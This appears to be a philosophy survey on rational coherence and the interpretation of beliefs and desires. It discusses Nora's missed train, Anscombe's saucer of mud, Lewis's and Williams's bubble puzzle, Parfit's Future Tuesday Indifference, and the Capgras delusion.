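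So incoherent attitudes can coexist only if at least one of them is inactive. But then, Lee argues, no requirement of coherence applies. Suppose you go to bed intending to make an omelette for breakfast, and you know that this takes eggs. In the morning you discover that a paper is due, work on it until noon, and never think about breakfast. You still intend to make an omelette and believe that this takes eggs, but you don't intend to break any. Nobody could reasonably criticize you for this, just as nobody could criticize you for not hearing a cry for help over the music in your headphones. If irrationality always deserves criticism, then you weren't irrational. You would have been if a strict requirement of coherence had applied to you, so none did. Lee concludes that we satisfy requirements of coherence whenever we are subject to them. On this view they describe how belief and intention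 work, and the "myth" of the title is that we can violate them.

The omelette argument depends on the premise that irrationality always deserves criticism. Lee acknowledges that some philosophers instead measure people against an ideal thinker with unlimited attention, and by that standard the distracted cook falls short even if blameless. Nora, with her emails, deserves criticism even without that standard, since she is avoiding the clock. Her case is not a counterexample to Lee's argument, because one can criticize her for the avoidance, and the argument requires only some cases in which nobody is to blame.

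The claim that nobody can have all three attitudes active at once seems weaker. Hearing a speech as a joke shows that we look for another description of the speaker before taking his words at face value, but not that another description must be correct. Nora has done so much to prepare for the trip that one could say her intention is real and something has gone badly wrong with it. An interpreter only needs to accept that such a description should be a last resort.

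### Fink's objections

Fink attacks Worsnip's account by looking at combinations of attitudes that disappear when their owner becomes aware of them. Suppose you intend to fix your car but have no belief about whether you intend to. Full transparency would require you to believe that you have this intention, but then you would no longer have the combination we wanted to examine. We can never find out whether you would keep these attitudes while fully aware of them, because you can't be fully aware of them while you have them.

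Taken strictly, the account would also count you as incoherent simply because you couldn't be aware of your attitudes. Under standard treatments of "if", any statement about what would happen under impossible conditions is true, so you would count as disposed to revise your attitudes if you were aware of them.

Fink considers two repairs. One is to say that a combination of attitudes is never incoherent if nobody can be aware of having it. But suppose you also intend that, if you intend to fix your car, you will believe that you intend to fix it. You now seem to be failing to carry out an intention, yet under this repair you would not count as incoherent. Even people with contradictory beliefs might not count as incoherent, since Fink doubts that anyone can be fully aware of having those either.

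The other repair is to use a thinner kind of awareness that doesn't involve belief. You could then be aware both of your intention and of your lack of any belief about it. Fink thinks that this would be so odd that you'd be bound to revise something, as if you had announced, "I intend to fix my car, but I don't believe that I do." On this account, anyone who has an attitude without believing that she has it would be incoherent. Forming the belief wouldn't help, because she would then need to believe that she had that belief, and so on without end, so no living person could be coherent.

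These are good objections to a general definition of incoherence, but they matter much less for Worsnip's account of Nora. None of her attitudes is about her own attitudes, so she can become aware of all of them without making any disappear. Someone who uses the condition as a working test can apply it to her and set the odd cases aside. But the later book says that all and only incoherent attitudes pass the test, and Fink's cases threaten that claim even if nobody treats it as a definition.

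Fogal mentions a change, due to Selim Berker, that may avoid the problem. We ask what you would do if all your attitudes were active at the same time, rather than what you would do if you knew about them. You can act on your intention to fix the car, say by ordering a part, while having no belief about the intention, and feel no pressure to revise. The combination is therefore coherent on this version, which seems right.

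Lee's claim is already about active attitudes, and Lee distinguishes activity from awareness. So the disappearing attitudes don't seem to threaten that claim, although Fink doesn't discuss Lee. But Lee and Berker both need to explain what it is for the *absence* of an attitude to be active. Nora can use her belief about half past eight in her reasoning, but it is harder to see how she uses her lack of an intention to leave. The most natural answer is that she is considering whether to leave and has not decided to.

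### Rival explanations of the clash

Fullhart and Martinez think Nora's attitudes clash because they can't all fit the world. A belief fits the world when it is true, and an intention fits when the agent carries it out. Suppose we describe some of the attitudes a person has and some she lacks. Her attitudes are coherent if and only if there is a possible world in which that description is still correct and every attitude she has fits.

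For Nora, we look for a world in which she catches the train and is right that this requires her to intend now to leave by half past. In any such world she intends to leave. But Nora as described doesn't intend to leave, so no such world fits the description. The second condition is needed here because without it, a world in which Nora does intend to leave would make her attitudes look coherent. The account also correctly treats her attitudes as coherent if she believes only that she has to *leave* by half past. There is then a world in which her sister pushes her out of the door and she catches the train without ever intending to leave.

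On this account, Nora can reason when she looks at the clock that unless she changes her mind, either she is wrong about what it takes to catch the train or she will miss it. Desires are harder for the account to explain. No possible world satisfies both a desire to stay at a party and a desire to leave it, yet being torn between them isn't incoherent. Fullhart and Martinez answer that such desires usually serve more general ones, such as having fun and getting enough sleep, which the person believes don't normally conflict. Bratman's explanation is simpler: someone who is torn hasn't settled what to do.

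Fogal starts instead from relations of support and opposition between attitudes. Some attitudes support another if, by their nature, anyone in whom they are active is disposed to have it too, and oppose it if that person is disposed not to have it. Support and opposition can be strong or weak, and other attitudes can outweigh them. Suppose someone intends to catch a train and believes they must leave before nine to do so. Together, these attitudes support an intention to leave on time and oppose an intention to stay at home until nine.

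In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Fogal and Risberg use these relations to explain why some attitudes fit together, some clash and some do neither, as with the three Superman siblings. Nora's attitudes would cohere if she intended to leave by half past eight, and clash if she intended to stay at home until nine.

The original Nora is harder to place because she hasn't decided to stay at home, but just lacks an intention to leave. Fogal gives the siblings another brother, who shares Tim's premises but hasn't considered whether he himself can fly. He isn't irrational merely because he hasn't drawn Tim's conclusion yet. If we treat Nora the same way, she is under strong pressure to form an intention while she is absorbed in her emails, but she isn't yet irrational. Worsnip would say she is already incoherent, since she would revise if she saw everything together, and so would Fullhart and Martinez,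 since no possible world fits her. Lee would say she isn't breaking any requirement. The disagreement matters less to an interpreter than it seems, because on any of these views we should expect Nora to change something when she notices the time.

Fogal and Risberg also object that accounts like Fullhart and Martinez's explain only why attitudes clash, not why they cohere. Even if Nora intends to leave on time, none of her attitudes is guaranteed to fit the world, since the railway may cancel the train, she may be wrong about the half past eight deadline, and she may trip on the stairs. So coherence can't be a guarantee of success, even if incoherence is a guarantee of some failure. Fullhart and Martinez suggest in reply that attitudes cohere when the success of some would guarantee the success of the rest. That works here, because if Nora catches the train and is right about the deadline,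 she has left on time. Fogal and Risberg doubt that it works generally, and they want matching explanations of coherence and incoherence, as "tall" and "short" both concern height. Wanting this is reasonable, but it isn't much of an objection to the explanation of why Nora's attitudes clash.

In *Coherence as Competence*, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) argues that typical cases of incoherence manifest bad dispositions, which in a range of other cases would lead someone to violate norms unrelated to coherence. If Nora tends to ignore what her plans require, she will also miss appointments that she has excellent reason to keep, and that tendency may be what we are criticizing. If she missed the time because a child fell downstairs, her attitudes have the same pattern, but there may be nothing wrong with her dispositions. This view fits our reactions to the two cases well. It bases the criticism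 on Nora's dispositions, so an observer who has seen only one morning may be unable to tell whether her lapse shows anything bad about her.

### Is there any reason to be coherent?

Niko Kolodny doubts that there are requirements to be coherent as such. As Lee reports his view, there are only reasons for and against particular attitudes. People who respond well to those reasons generally end up with attitudes that fit together, and we mistake this by-product for a separate requirement. If Nora has good reason to visit her aunt, she has good reason to leave on time. If she has no good reason to visit, she should drop the trip. Either way, we can say what she should do without mentioning coherence. If she is going to steal her aunt's silver, it would be odd to think she has any reason to get up and make her plan coherent.

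Lee replies that coherence can matter even if we have no reason to be coherent. On this view, the requirements of coherence are standards for determining whether someone believes or intends something at all. Worsnip, who takes no side on whether we have reason to be coherent, also gives coherence a central role in how we attribute attitudes. Nora the thief may have no reason to make her attitudes fit together. But if she keeps sitting there with the clock in full view, we have reason to doubt that she ever intended to catch the train.

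## Wanting a saucer of mud: coherent attitudes that make no sense

Nora's attitudes make sense individually but not together. A want can also be baffling when it doesn't clash with anything. In the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*, a man says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what it is for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it.

If a man said that he just wanted a saucer of mud, most listeners would guess that he was making a philosophical point. Anscombe thinks that a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he sees in the mud. Perhaps it symbolises something, or he enjoys the feel of it, or he would like to have something to call his own. Any of these would help us understand him. If he rejects them all and repeats that he just wants it, we no longer understand what he means by "want". *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond 1981) quotes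 Anscombe's requirement that a man "should see what he wants under the aspect of some good".

The requirement is lenient. The man meets it if he believes the mud will cure his rheumatism, even if he is wrong, because health is a good thing. The good he has in mind needn't be moral or outweigh the drawbacks. Anscombe even finds a good in Satan's resolution "Evil, be thou my good", which is the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. But what he has in mind must be one of the many forms of good, so "It's brown" isn't enough unless he can explain what is good about brown.

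This man's attitudes don't clash in any of the ways described in the previous section. He may get his mud sensibly, by taking a saucer into the garden after rain and filling it with a spoon. If he saw all his attitudes clearly and together, he would have no reason to revise any of them. If something is wrong, it must be what he wants. Yao (2019) accordingly argues in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* that Anscombe's kind of requirement has to restrict the content of desires and can't be purely formal. On Yao's view, the intelligibility at stake is the kind we need in order to hold attitudes such as resentment toward people.

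Many philosophers reject the requirement because they think we often do things intentionally without seeing any good in them (Frey 2023). Someone peeling the label off a beer bottle, for example, may see nothing good in doing so. If these critics are right, seeing some good in a thing isn't part of wanting it. But an interpreter might still need to presume that people usually want things that are good in some way, because otherwise she may be unable to tell what they want.

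### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the man eats his saucer of mud. He may have wanted mud, or he may have wanted chocolate pudding and mistaken the mud for it. An observer sees only his behavior, which depends on both his beliefs and his desires, so she can attribute different desires to him if she also adjusts the beliefs she attributes. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), showed how widely the beliefs and desires that fit the same behavior can vary.

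In Lewis's simplified picture, an interpretation gives each possible world, or complete way that everything might be, a probability and a score. The probability is how likely the agent takes that world to be before he has any evidence, and the score is how much he would like it to be actual. Evidence changes the probabilities in the usual way. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the agent received, he would then do something that ranks at least as high as any alternative by the updated probabilities and the scores.

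Consider two worlds in which the agent has exactly the same evidence and behaves in exactly the same way. In one, the rest of the universe is much as we suppose, while in the other, everything he never observes is horrendously nasty. Lewis argues that an interpreter can swap the probabilities and scores of these two worlds without affecting the fit, because the fit depends only on the total probability and average score of all the worlds that share that evidence and behaviour. Enough such swaps can turn a sensible interpretation into one on which the agent is convinced that horrors lie just out of sight, or wants them to. Lewis called his simplifications "dire" and conceded that he had left out the causal side of action, but he conjectured that a fuller treatment would give the same result.

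His remedy was to add a version of charity on which the interpreter ascribes attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life, including mistaken ones if the agent has lived among deceptions. This charity also favours natural contents, which group together things that are really alike. For instance, we should interpret people as wanting "to live a long time" rather than "to live a long time unless I was born on a Monday, in which case to live for an even number of weeks".

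The bias is only a presumption. Lewis considers an operation called quaddition, which is like addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 if either number is too big. Someone doing sums counts as intending to add without any special evidence, even if she has never dealt with numbers big enough for the two operations to give different answers. She could intend to quadd instead, but she would have to do something special, such as explicitly resolving to quadd from now on to tease philosophers.

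### Sally and the tomato

In a more everyday example from Pautz (2021), Sally, an ancestor of ours who lived before language, sees a ripe tomato and picks it. An interpreter could say that she believes it is a tomato and wants to eat a tomato, or that she believes it is a chunk of mud and wants to eat mud. Either pair of attitudes would lead her to pick it, and neither involves a conflict between means and end.

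Sally's perceptions don't rule out the second interpretation. She can see something red and round, and mud is usually neither, but the perverse interpreter can add that Sally believes mud grows red and round on vines. Sally can't correct this by talking, and she picks the same fruit either way. Further observations, such as Sally's lack of interest in the riverbank, might conflict with this interpretation, but the interpreter can keep adding beliefs to explain them, for instance that what lies on the riverbank isn't mud.

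In a review for the journal *Mind*, Pautz describes a case in which an enemy throws a rock at Sally and she jumps aside. A perverse interpretation is that she believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that jumping aside will magically bring it back. A real person could conceivably have one of these attitudes. The interpretation is perverse because it needs all three errors at once to explain a perfectly sensible action.

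### The bubble puzzle

Lewis's argument is harder to dismiss than these cases because it concerns parts of the world that the agent never perceives or affects. Robert Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops it into what he calls the bubble puzzle. His interpreter knows everything that Karl perceives, every choice he makes, and what he would choose given other evidence. She may also assume that Karl has consistent beliefs, updates them properly, and chooses what his beliefs and desires favour. She still can't work out what he believes and wants.

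Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. The obvious explanation is that he believes he lives in a normal world and prefers being rich in it to being poor in it. A rival explanation is that he believes he lives in a bubble a few hundred miles across, with things behaving as usual only inside it, and prefers being rich in that kind of world to being poor in it. Under each interpretation, he thinks the other kind of world is too unlikely to bother about, and both interpretations explain why he hits the seesaw.

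Williams generalises this by sorting possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if no evidence Karl could receive and no act he could choose separates them. A normal world shares a cell with a twin that matches it inside the bubble but is void outside it. On the theory of choice that Lewis's argument needs, the value of any act depends only on the probability and average score of each cell. New evidence changes the probability of whole cells but not the proportions inside them, even if it makes Karl only more confident of something and never certain. So the interpreter may distribute probability inside a cell as she likes, provided that the cell's total probability and average score stay the same. She could swap the twins' probabilities, put all the cell's probability on the void world, or leave the distribution undefined.

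Decision theorists have proved that an agent's preferences can determine its degrees of belief and its values, but the proofs require preferences over a much richer range of options than people have. For example, as Williams says, nobody gets to choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over.

The size of the bubble depends on what counts as perceiving something. It may be just a windowless room or, for someone looking at the stars, something enormous. But the bubble never includes everything, and if only rational choice in the light of evidence determined what Karl thinks, there would be no fact of the matter about what he thinks is outside it.

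### Why the theory of choice matters

Lewis's swap preserves fit only if Karl evaluates acts by evidential decision theory. On this theory, the value of an act is the average score of the worlds where he performs it, weighted by how probable each world is given that he does. On causal decision theory, its main rival, the value of an act is the average of how well it would turn out under each set of background conditions the agent can't affect, weighted by how probable those conditions are. The two theories can give different values when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

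Williams illustrates the difference with a politician who may or may not announce a progressive tax. She is nearly certain that the world is ordinary, but assigns 2% probability to hellfire outside her bubble. The table uses 49% for each of the ordinary worlds because Williams's sums require it, although his paper prints 48%.

| World | Original probability and score | After Lewis's swap |
|---|---|---|
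| Hellfire outside, she announces | 1%, −100 | 49%, 10 |
| Hellfire outside, she doesn't | 1%, −100 | 1%, −100 |
| Ordinary, she announces | 49%, 10 | 1%, −100 |
| Ordinary, she doesn't | 49%, 0 | 49%, 0 |

On the original attitudes, both theories give announcing the tax a value of 7.8. After the swap, announcing it is evidence of distant hellfire, which is 98% likely given that she announces the tax and 2% likely given that she doesn't. Evidential decision theory uses the 98%, and because the swap also made hellfire with the tax worth 10, the value is still 7.8. Causal decision theory uses the unconditional probabilities of the two backgrounds, because a tax can't cause hellfire beyond the bubble. Those probabilities are now equal, so the value of announcing is half of 10 plus half of −100, or −45.

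Not announcing would then be worth −50, so with only two options she would announce the tax on either interpretation. But suppose she could also resign. She hardly expects to do so, and resigning is worth −20 to her whatever lies outside. Her original attitudes still favour announcing, while the swapped ones favour resigning. The two interpretations predict different choices, so they can't both fit. Lewis's sketch therefore fails on causal decision theory, the theory he accepted.

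Williams found that a different swap works. The interpreter exchanges both the probabilities and the scores of the two backgrounds, so hellfire gets the ordinary world's 98% and its scores of 10 and 0, and the ordinary world gets hellfire's 2% and its scores of −100. Announcing is still worth 7.8 and not announcing is still worth −2. On this interpretation, the politician is nearly certain that there is hellfire beyond the horizon, and is quite content with it. So Lewis's conjecture was right about causal decision theory, though the argument he sketched doesn't establish it.

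### Making the agent as reasonable as possible

Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a summary of his book of the same name, defends the solution that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes the agent most rational, both structurally and substantively. The politician who is content with hellfire has attitudes that fit together, but she has no good reason to expect hellfire. The ordinary interpretation makes her more reasonable, so on this view it is correct.

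Williams explains what perceptual states represent by their biological function, rather than by this method. On his account, Sally sees something red and round because she is in a state whose function is to be caused by red, round things. What she sees gives her reasons for belief. The correct interpretation can still attribute mistakes to her, because reasonable people make them. In one of his examples, Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls down.

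Pautz is sympathetic to the general approach but doubts the details. He thinks how things look to Sally gives her reasons, and that this depends only on what happens inside her, whereas the function of an inner state depends on its history. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) considers a duplicate of Sally that forms by chance in a lifeless world. None of its states has a function, and he denies that its experiences give it any reason to believe something round is there. On either view the real Sally has a reason to believe a tomato is there, so this dispute doesn't help the mud interpretation.

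Pautz also objects that Williams makes belief depend too much on a creature's internal workings. Williams had required a separate inner state for each belief, which would deny Sally's beliefs to a twin with the same experiences and behaviour whose neural network doesn't divide up in that way. Williams concedes that this requirement needs fixing, and now says that an interpretation should suit the kind of mind in question, whether it thinks in something like sentences or something like maps. But he still thinks internal workings matter, since a creature that looked up all its responses in a giant table would be "as dumb as a toaster" however rich its experiences.

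Pautz also thinks that Sally couldn't believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth unless she had a language to express it, and that Williams's theory wrongly allows her to believe it without one. Williams accepts that his theory allows this. If a creature without language can close the gate once eleven sheep have gone into the pen because it believes there are eleven, he sees no reason why one with a vastly better memory couldn't have beliefs about much larger numbers.

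These objections don't defeat the appeal to substantive rationality. Pautz asks a more relevant question in his review, which is what makes a basic desire unreasonable. Williams says much more about reasons for belief than about reasons for desire, yet an interpreter needs both kinds of reason to rule out that Sally wants the rock to hit her. Pautz suggests that pleasures and pains may simply give her reasons to want some things and avoid others. That would help with the tomato, since tomatoes taste better than mud. It would also extend Anscombe's requirement to creatures who can't answer questions, because the interpreter could look for something good about a tomato without having to ask Sally.

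### Whether perception is enough

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks Williams doesn't need the interpreter to ask whether Sally's thoughts are reasonable. If her perception already represents things as one metre apart, she can use that relation in thought and repeat it to think about something 200 metres away, even if she perceives nothing beyond 100. With colours and other perceptible features added, she can think about things well outside the bubble.

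Williams replies that Chalmers hasn't shown why perception represents distance in the first place. A deviant relation could match ordinary distance everywhere inside Sally's bubble and differ from it outside. Whenever ordinary distance causes her perceptual state, the deviant relation holds too. So if the state's function is to respond to ordinary distance, it seems equally to have the function of responding to the deviant relation. Looking at her ancestors doesn't help, because we can choose a relation that also matches ordinary distance in their surroundings. A richer theory of perception might exclude such relations, but it would need a further principle, and then it would no longer be obviously more economical than Williams's theory.

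Chalmers has another objection, which Williams's reply doesn't address. We find it easy to imagine people who are completely amoral, and only a little harder to imagine people who refuse to learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions, or who systematically avoids the means to her ends. Chalmers takes this as evidence that formal rationality matters far more than substantive rationality to having beliefs and desires.

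This is a good point about single departures from good sense. But we can recognise an embezzler's amorality, like the students' mistake in the card experiment, only because most of what he thinks makes sense. If an interpreter were free to attribute only unreasonable beliefs and desires to him, she couldn't tell from formal rationality alone whether he was stealing money or rescuing banknotes from a fire he believed was about to start. The example does show that an interpreter must be willing to attribute unreasonable desires when the evidence for them is strong enough.

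### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

Derek Parfit described such a desire in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those that will come on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He doesn't believe that Tuesday's pains are less real or that he will be a different person by then. His indifference is, in Parfit's words, "a bare fact".

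Parfit thought this irrational, and most people agree. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on whether great intelligence is compatible with any goal, claims that if the man were fully rational, he would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. The essay reasons similarly about a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. But this assumes that rationality includes substantive good sense. No formal requirement obliges the man to treat agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday alike, unless we have already decided that the day can't be part of what he cares about. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem about preferences in general.

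In a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Sharon Street argues that a fully coherent eccentric of this kind becomes intelligible if we describe him in enough detail, although he may be very unlike anyone we know. She thinks he seems absurd only because we picture an ordinary person with one inexplicable quirk and haven't thought through what his life would be like.

In Parfit's description, the man minds Tuesday's pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he cheerfully books an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday to avoid a headache on Wednesday, and at midnight he is horrified. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, reports Street's observation that the man's earlier and later selves would be at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. He might pay a large deposit on Monday so that he can't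 afford to cancel. His attitudes may fit together at each moment, but they hardly look coherent over his life as a whole.

Alternatively, he might not mind the pain even while he is having it. Then his selves don't conflict, and he makes the same plans every day of the week. But it is no longer clear that what he feels on Tuesdays is agony, and if it isn't, his not caring isn't very odd. Either way, the added details make him easier to understand partly because they make his indifference less like the bare fact that Parfit described.

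The man is also quite predictable. Anyone who knows about his indifference can work out which appointments he will accept, what he will pay to move a headache from Wednesday to Tuesday, and, on Parfit's version, when he will start to scream. So anyone who holds that only sensible desires are interpretable must give up that view. The weaker view that Lewis and Williams share can accommodate him. Like the woman who resolves to quadd, he makes his unusual attitude clear. He explains his preference, pays to act on it, and rejects every more ordinary explanation, such as penance or a bet. At some point, an interpretation that gave him a more sensible preference would need so many extra assumptions that it would no longer make him more reasonable overall.

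Street's side also has to concede that the man, like the embezzler, makes sense to us only because we assume most of his other attitudes are reasonable. Without that assumption, we could equally say that he cares about Tuesdays as much as anyone and believes that booking an operation is the surest way to prevent it. That interpretation is also formally coherent, and with enough further changes to his beliefs it would fit anything he did.

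Anscombe could still say that we don't understand him. We know what he will do, but we can't see what he finds appealing about moving pain to Tuesday, any more than we can see the appeal of the mud. That seems right, but an interpreter needs a different kind of understanding to say what someone wants. She needs evidence that favours one assignment of attitudes over its rivals, and formal coherence can't provide it, because the rivals can be just as coherent. If she knew only that Sally's attitudes didn't clash, she couldn't tell whether Sally wanted the tomato or the mud.

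## The Capgras delusion: a belief at odds with the believer's conduct

Lucchelli and Spinnler (2007), in *The case of lost Wilma*, describe Fred, a 59-year-old man whose mental abilities were declining. He came home one day and asked his wife Wilma where Wilma was. When she answered that she was right there, he firmly denied it and said Wilma had probably gone out and would be back later.

Fred had the Capgras delusion, the belief that a double has replaced someone, usually a partner or relative. It is named after Joseph Capgras, a French psychiatrist who described it with a colleague in 1923.

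Some patients with the Capgras delusion insist that their wife has been replaced by an impostor who looks just like her, but they go on living with the woman and neither search for their wife nor report her missing. Most people who believed this would want to know who the woman was and what had happened to their wife, but these patients don't seem to. It is therefore unclear whether they believe what they say, since much of their conduct counts against it.

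If Fred thought, as he said, that Wilma had gone out for a while, that explains why he didn't search for her. It doesn't explain who he thought was answering to her name.

### How often patients act on the delusion

Other patients do act on what they say. *Capgras Syndrome Triggered by Marital Separation*, a recent case report, describes a 46-year-old woman who became convinced that impostors had replaced her husband and 14-year-old daughter. She began locking her bedroom door at night and refused to eat meals her husband cooked. Zigic and Aljukic (2025), in *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression*, describe an 84-year-old man who told his wife that she wasn't his wife, demanded her identity card, and threatened to report her to the police. When she locked herself in the bathroom, he broke down the door. Asking for the card was a sensible way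 to check who she was, but he threatened to report the supposed impostor rather than his wife's disappearance.

Single case reports can't show how common such behaviour is, because doctors are more likely to write up dramatic cases. For *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019) searched the clinical records of a mental health service in north London and found 34 patients with the delusion. Fourteen thought that the impostor meant harm, and six were verbally abusive or hostile to the supposed impostor. The researchers found no record of physical violence, and they assume that staff would have noted any, since such services watch closely for risk.

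Published cases look more violent. *Capgras syndrome in children and adolescents* (2024), a review of 38 published cases, found aggression in 31.5% of them. Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell (2025), in *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending*, collected 16 cases of severe violence by people with Capgras or related delusions, 13 of whom had Capgras. But they searched specifically for severe violence, so their review can't show how often it occurs.

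Violence is also a poor measure of whether patients act on the delusion. The records of 20 of the 34 London patients contain no mention of malice by the impostor, and a patient who thinks the impostor is harmless has little reason to attack. A better measure would be how many patients looked for the missing person, but none of these figures covers that. So the mismatch between what patients say and what they do isn't universal, but these reviews don't show how common it is.

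### Irrationality within a rational pattern

Davidson thought that only a largely rational creature could be irrational. In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he illustrates irrationality with a mistake of his own. One spring afternoon in Princeton he walked into the house next door, thinking he was at home. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it was kind of her. When he saw that the furniture was different, he supposed that his wife had been rearranging it. He began to realise where he was only when he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own.

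Davidson held that no factual belief is irrational by itself, however strange it seems to others, and that a person is irrational when their attitudes conflict by their own standards. He accepted that people should consider other hypotheses when their explanations become far-fetched, but he had failed to do so. Similarly, thinking that a woman only looks like one's wife is not incoherent by itself, since some people have identical twins. Fred's belief is a problem because it fits so badly with everything else he knew about Wilma and about who was likely to be in his house.

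Davidson doesn't think this excuses people whose standards are low, because some standards aren't optional. Anyone who has beliefs at all must mostly follow them, for example by favouring the hypothesis best supported by all their evidence. He says that there is no definite list of these standards and that we can't settle in advance which departures from them we will be able to understand. But the more extreme the irrationality we attribute to someone, the less clear it becomes how to describe any of their attitudes, until there is nothing left to interpret.

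Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) discusses why irrationality is hard to explain. We normally explain a belief or action by giving the person's reasons, but if those reasons are good enough, the person isn't irrational. If we mention only a physical cause, such as a blow to the head, we leave out what makes the belief irrational. Davidson therefore looks for an attitude that causes the belief or action without being a reason for it.

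Such causes are common between people. Someone who wants you to come into her garden grows a beautiful flower there, and you go in to look at it. Her desire caused your desire to go in, but it wasn't your reason for going in, and you may not have known about it. Davidson suggests that parts of a single mind can affect one another in the same way.

In one of Davidson's examples, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and has good evidence that he will fail again. The thought is painful, so he dwells on his own charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes that he will pass. His wish to avoid pain caused this belief but isn't evidence for it. Davidson supposes that a boundary in Carlos's mind separates the comforting belief from the rule that he should go by all his evidence. With such a boundary, Carlos can believe both that he will pass and that he will fail. But according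 to Davidson, he can't put the two together and believe an obvious contradiction.

Each part of a divided mind has to be more coherent than the whole, with beliefs and desires that support one another. The parts can overlap, since both of Carlos's beliefs depend on the same knowledge of what a driving test is. Davidson took the idea of a divided mind from Freud, but he declined to say how many parts there are or what they are like.

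Carlos has a motive for his belief, but it isn't clear that patients with Capgras do. One could suggest a motive for the 46-year-old woman, whose delusion began soon after she learned that her husband had been having an affair and wanted a divorce. It might have been less painful to think that the man in her house wasn't her husband. But this doesn't explain why she also came to think that her daughter wasn't her daughter.

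### Whether incoherence removes attitudes or hides them

Davidson sometimes says that we couldn't identify the attitudes of a very incoherent agent, and sometimes that such an agent wouldn't have any. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as a doctor's inability to identify a patient's disease doesn't mean that the patient has none.

The stronger claim relies on the connections between beliefs. As Ludwig points out, we wouldn't say that someone believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers have space inside them, and much else. A case from Stephen Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* supports this. President McKinley's assassination shook Mrs T in her youth, and in old age she lost most of her memory. She could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but not whether he was dead, or what it is to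 be dead. She seems to have lost the belief, since it is hard to accept that she still had it and the people around her just couldn't detect it.

But this argument shows only that a belief needs its closest connections, not that the whole mind must be coherent. Ludwig accepts that such observations leave room for an agent who has many inconsistent beliefs and mostly reasons badly. To rule out such an agent, he relies on our growing reluctance to call someone an agent as their coherence declines. This reluctance is good evidence about how we use the word "agent", but a realist can reply that the attitudes are still there and we have lost track of them.

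Ludwig's answer to Christopher Cherniak has the same limit. Cherniak proposed that there could be people who find our hardest inferences easy and our easiest ones hard. Ludwig doubts this, because such people would need our concepts to make the hard inferences, and nobody who missed the simplest consequences of a concept would have that concept. He may be right, but his argument again concerns the inferences closest to a concept.

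Unlike Mrs T, Fred could still say that he knew Wilma well and that she was the mother of his sons, so he hadn't lost track of who she was or what a wife is. Davidson's argument therefore gives us no reason to deny that he had beliefs about her. At most, it makes it uncertain whether he had the delusional one.

The London records also suggest that patients can still be interpreted when a good deal is wrong with their thinking. Of the 34 patients, 25 had other delusions and 13 had disordered thinking, such as jumping rapidly between ideas. Staff still recorded whom each patient took for an impostor, and sometimes why. Six patients said the impostor looked different. However, Currell and colleagues counted only patients whose records described the content of the delusion, so they would have missed anyone too confused to explain it.

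These additional symptoms also make it risky to treat the Capgras delusion as one strange belief in an otherwise orderly mind. *The syndrome of Capgras* (2008) argues that researchers drew the wrong conclusions about Capgras's own patient because they studied her delusion apart from the rest of her illness.

Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, denies that even the parts of a mind must be rational. He describes a component modelled on Freud's id, which fulfils wishes in an infantile way and largely ignores rational norms. If such a component is scientifically possible, then rationality isn't necessary for having attitudes, even if Freud was wrong about human beings. Davidson could answer that the component's states aren't really beliefs and desires, because they lack the right connections. But if he can say this about every irrational component anyone describes,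 no example could count against his view.

### Whether the patient believes it

In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti argues that delusions are beliefs even though they violate the constraints that Davidson and others place on belief. She grants that delusions often fit badly with the person's other beliefs, resist evidence, and fail to guide action. But ordinary beliefs have the same faults. Prejudiced people ignore evidence against their prejudices, and hypocrites don't do what they sincerely say everyone should do. If we count the prejudices and the hypocrites' professed views as beliefs, we can't refuse to count delusions as beliefs just because they are irrational.

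Davidson can accept much of this, since he never said that each belief had to be rational. Bortolotti's comparison works better against anyone who concludes, just from a patient's failure to search for his wife, that he doesn't believe she is missing. Beliefs lead to action only with motivation and planning, which the patient may lack. Of the ten London patients who had taken a standard test of mental functioning, six scored below the normal range.

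Others deny that the patient's words express a belief. The psychiatrist German Berrios called delusions "empty speech acts", which sound like assertions but don't express the speaker's beliefs. The philosopher Gregory Currie suggests that deluded patients imagine something and mistake their imagining for a belief. Both proposals explain why a patient might do nothing, since people don't usually act on what they only imagine.

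These proposals are less plausible for patients who act on their delusions. The woman who wouldn't eat her husband's cooking behaved as we would expect if she believed a stranger had made it and feared what the stranger might do. The old man's demand for an identity card likewise makes sense if he believed the woman wasn't his wife and wanted to prove it. Berrios or Currie could still be right about patients whose delusion affects only what they say.

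Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways we regard as typical of someone who believes it. A man who believed that an impostor had replaced his wife would typically say so, feel alarmed, infer that his wife was somewhere else, and look for her. A patient may have only some of these dispositions. If the split is even enough, then on this view there is no yes-or-no answer to whether he believes it, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

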